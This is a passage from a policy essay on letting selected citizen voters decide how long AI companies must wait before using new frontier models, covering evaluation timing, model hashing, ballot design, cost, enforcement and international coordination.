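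Anthropic's own waiting period is too short for either group. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training. Evaluators would be halfway through their tests when that period ended.

A company could also use up the waiting period by handing over evidence late. The wait should therefore start when evaluators confirm that they have the evidence they need, and the law should specify what happens if nobody has decided by the last day. Under Amodei's rule, the company could then go ahead. If the law instead kept the limit in place until a vote lifted it, the company would have a reason to hand over evidence quickly.

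#### The evidence

Much of the evidence would be confidential, as it was in METR's study of Anthropic. An exam council of 50 people would be much less likely to leak it than a group of 10,000. But council members would need security clearance, and whoever granted it could keep out critics of the company or the government.

Pre-voters would have to decide from a summary and trust the people who had seen the rest. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Tang points out a further gap. When a company publishes evidence that a model is safe, outsiders can't confirm that the company is using the same model it tested, or that the records are complete. Tang says operating systems do better, because each component now usually has a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Evaluators could publish the hash of the model they tested, and inspectors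 could later check it against the hash of the model in use. Pre-voters would then know, without seeing any secrets, that the report was about the right model, though not whether the tests were good.

#### The vote

A ballot with three options could give a misleading result. Suppose 40% of pre-voters want to let the company use the model, 35% want another 90 days, and 25% want a ban until the model passes a particular test. If the option with the most votes wins, the company can use the model even though 60% of voters wanted it to wait. Two questions would avoid this: whether the wait should end on day 60, and how long it should continue if it doesn't. The second would count only if the answer to the first was no.

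Frequent votes would be expensive. If five companies each trained three such models a year, the state would need 15 votes. Paying the 10,000 pre-voters would cost $8 million per vote, or $120 million a year, and they would spend 60 days in training. It would make more sense to ask pre-voters once a year what condition a model must meet before the wait can end. The exam council or a panel of evaluators could then judge whether each model had met it. That way, a representative group would make the value judgment, and people who can understand the report would make the technical one.

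Voters should also know that a single extension would change little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait after every new frontier model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland, who works on that project, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both results come from the same model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

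Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay, so a year's delay would require a wait of roughly 174 days after every model. The wait would probably have to be longer still, because longer waits seem to add less delay per day. Pre-voters who wanted an extra year would have to reject the 60 to 90 days offered and set a much longer standing wait.

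Other limits may do even less. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. According to Lifland's model, this delay of about six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

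#### Enforcement

A vote to extend the wait would achieve nothing if the government couldn't act on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* on a draft law that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Under such a law, a judge could overrule 10,000 pre-voters who thought a risk unacceptable but not imminent. Amodei's November outline is stronger. It would let the government block both the release of a model and its use inside a company, subject to a defined administrative process.

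Breaches would be hard to see because they would happen inside the company. If a new model suggested a better training method to an engineer, the public would not see it. Evaluators with employee-level access could look for such use. If the law copied Anthropic's own wait, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says still allows work on safety and security, evaluators would also have to police that exemption. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for research, so evaluators would often have to decide which purpose a project served.

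The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves another loophole, because a company could release many improvements that are each too small to count. Lifland generously assumed that the wait applied to every improvement, so a rule with a threshold might gain even less time. No exam or lottery can fix this, and a legislature would have to define the phrase before anyone voted.

### People outside the border

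About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American electorate decided whether to let a stronger model build the next one, the other 96% would have no vote, although a catastrophe could kill them too.

The gap could change the decision even if every voter were well informed. If a longer wait removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, it would save about 8,200 lives on average, about 340 of them American if the deaths were spread evenly. Voters who counted only fellow citizens would undercount the benefit by a factor of 24, while bearing much of the cost to American companies and their workers. Training wouldn't correct this, because these voters would have made no factual mistake.

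But an American vote to slow down might also fail to protect anybody. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.

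A worldwide draw would include the people at risk. But of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States, and Congress is very unlikely to let such a group bind American companies. A worldwide exam would produce a less representative group, since people with good schooling and an exam in their own language would pass more often.

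Some proposals would include foreigners without creating a single global electorate. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a network of partners who would hold local discussions to a common plan and combine the results. Another option is an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to consider AI. A permanent climate assembly, for example, could discuss AI's effects on the environment. Citizens' Track on AI proposes connecting community assemblies with international talks. A national electorate could use any of these to learn what people abroad think, but those people would still have no vote.

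Several countries could instead hold separate draws, with each country's chosen voters deciding whether its companies should wait longer if the other countries' companies do too. A yes would take effect only if every country said yes and inspectors could check that all of them complied. No country would then slow down alone, which would remove the stag hunt's zero payoff for doing so. But each country would have to believe the others' results, and Americans would have little reason to trust a draw run by the Chinese Communist Party. An outside body would have to oversee the draw, the briefing and the count in both the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to that.
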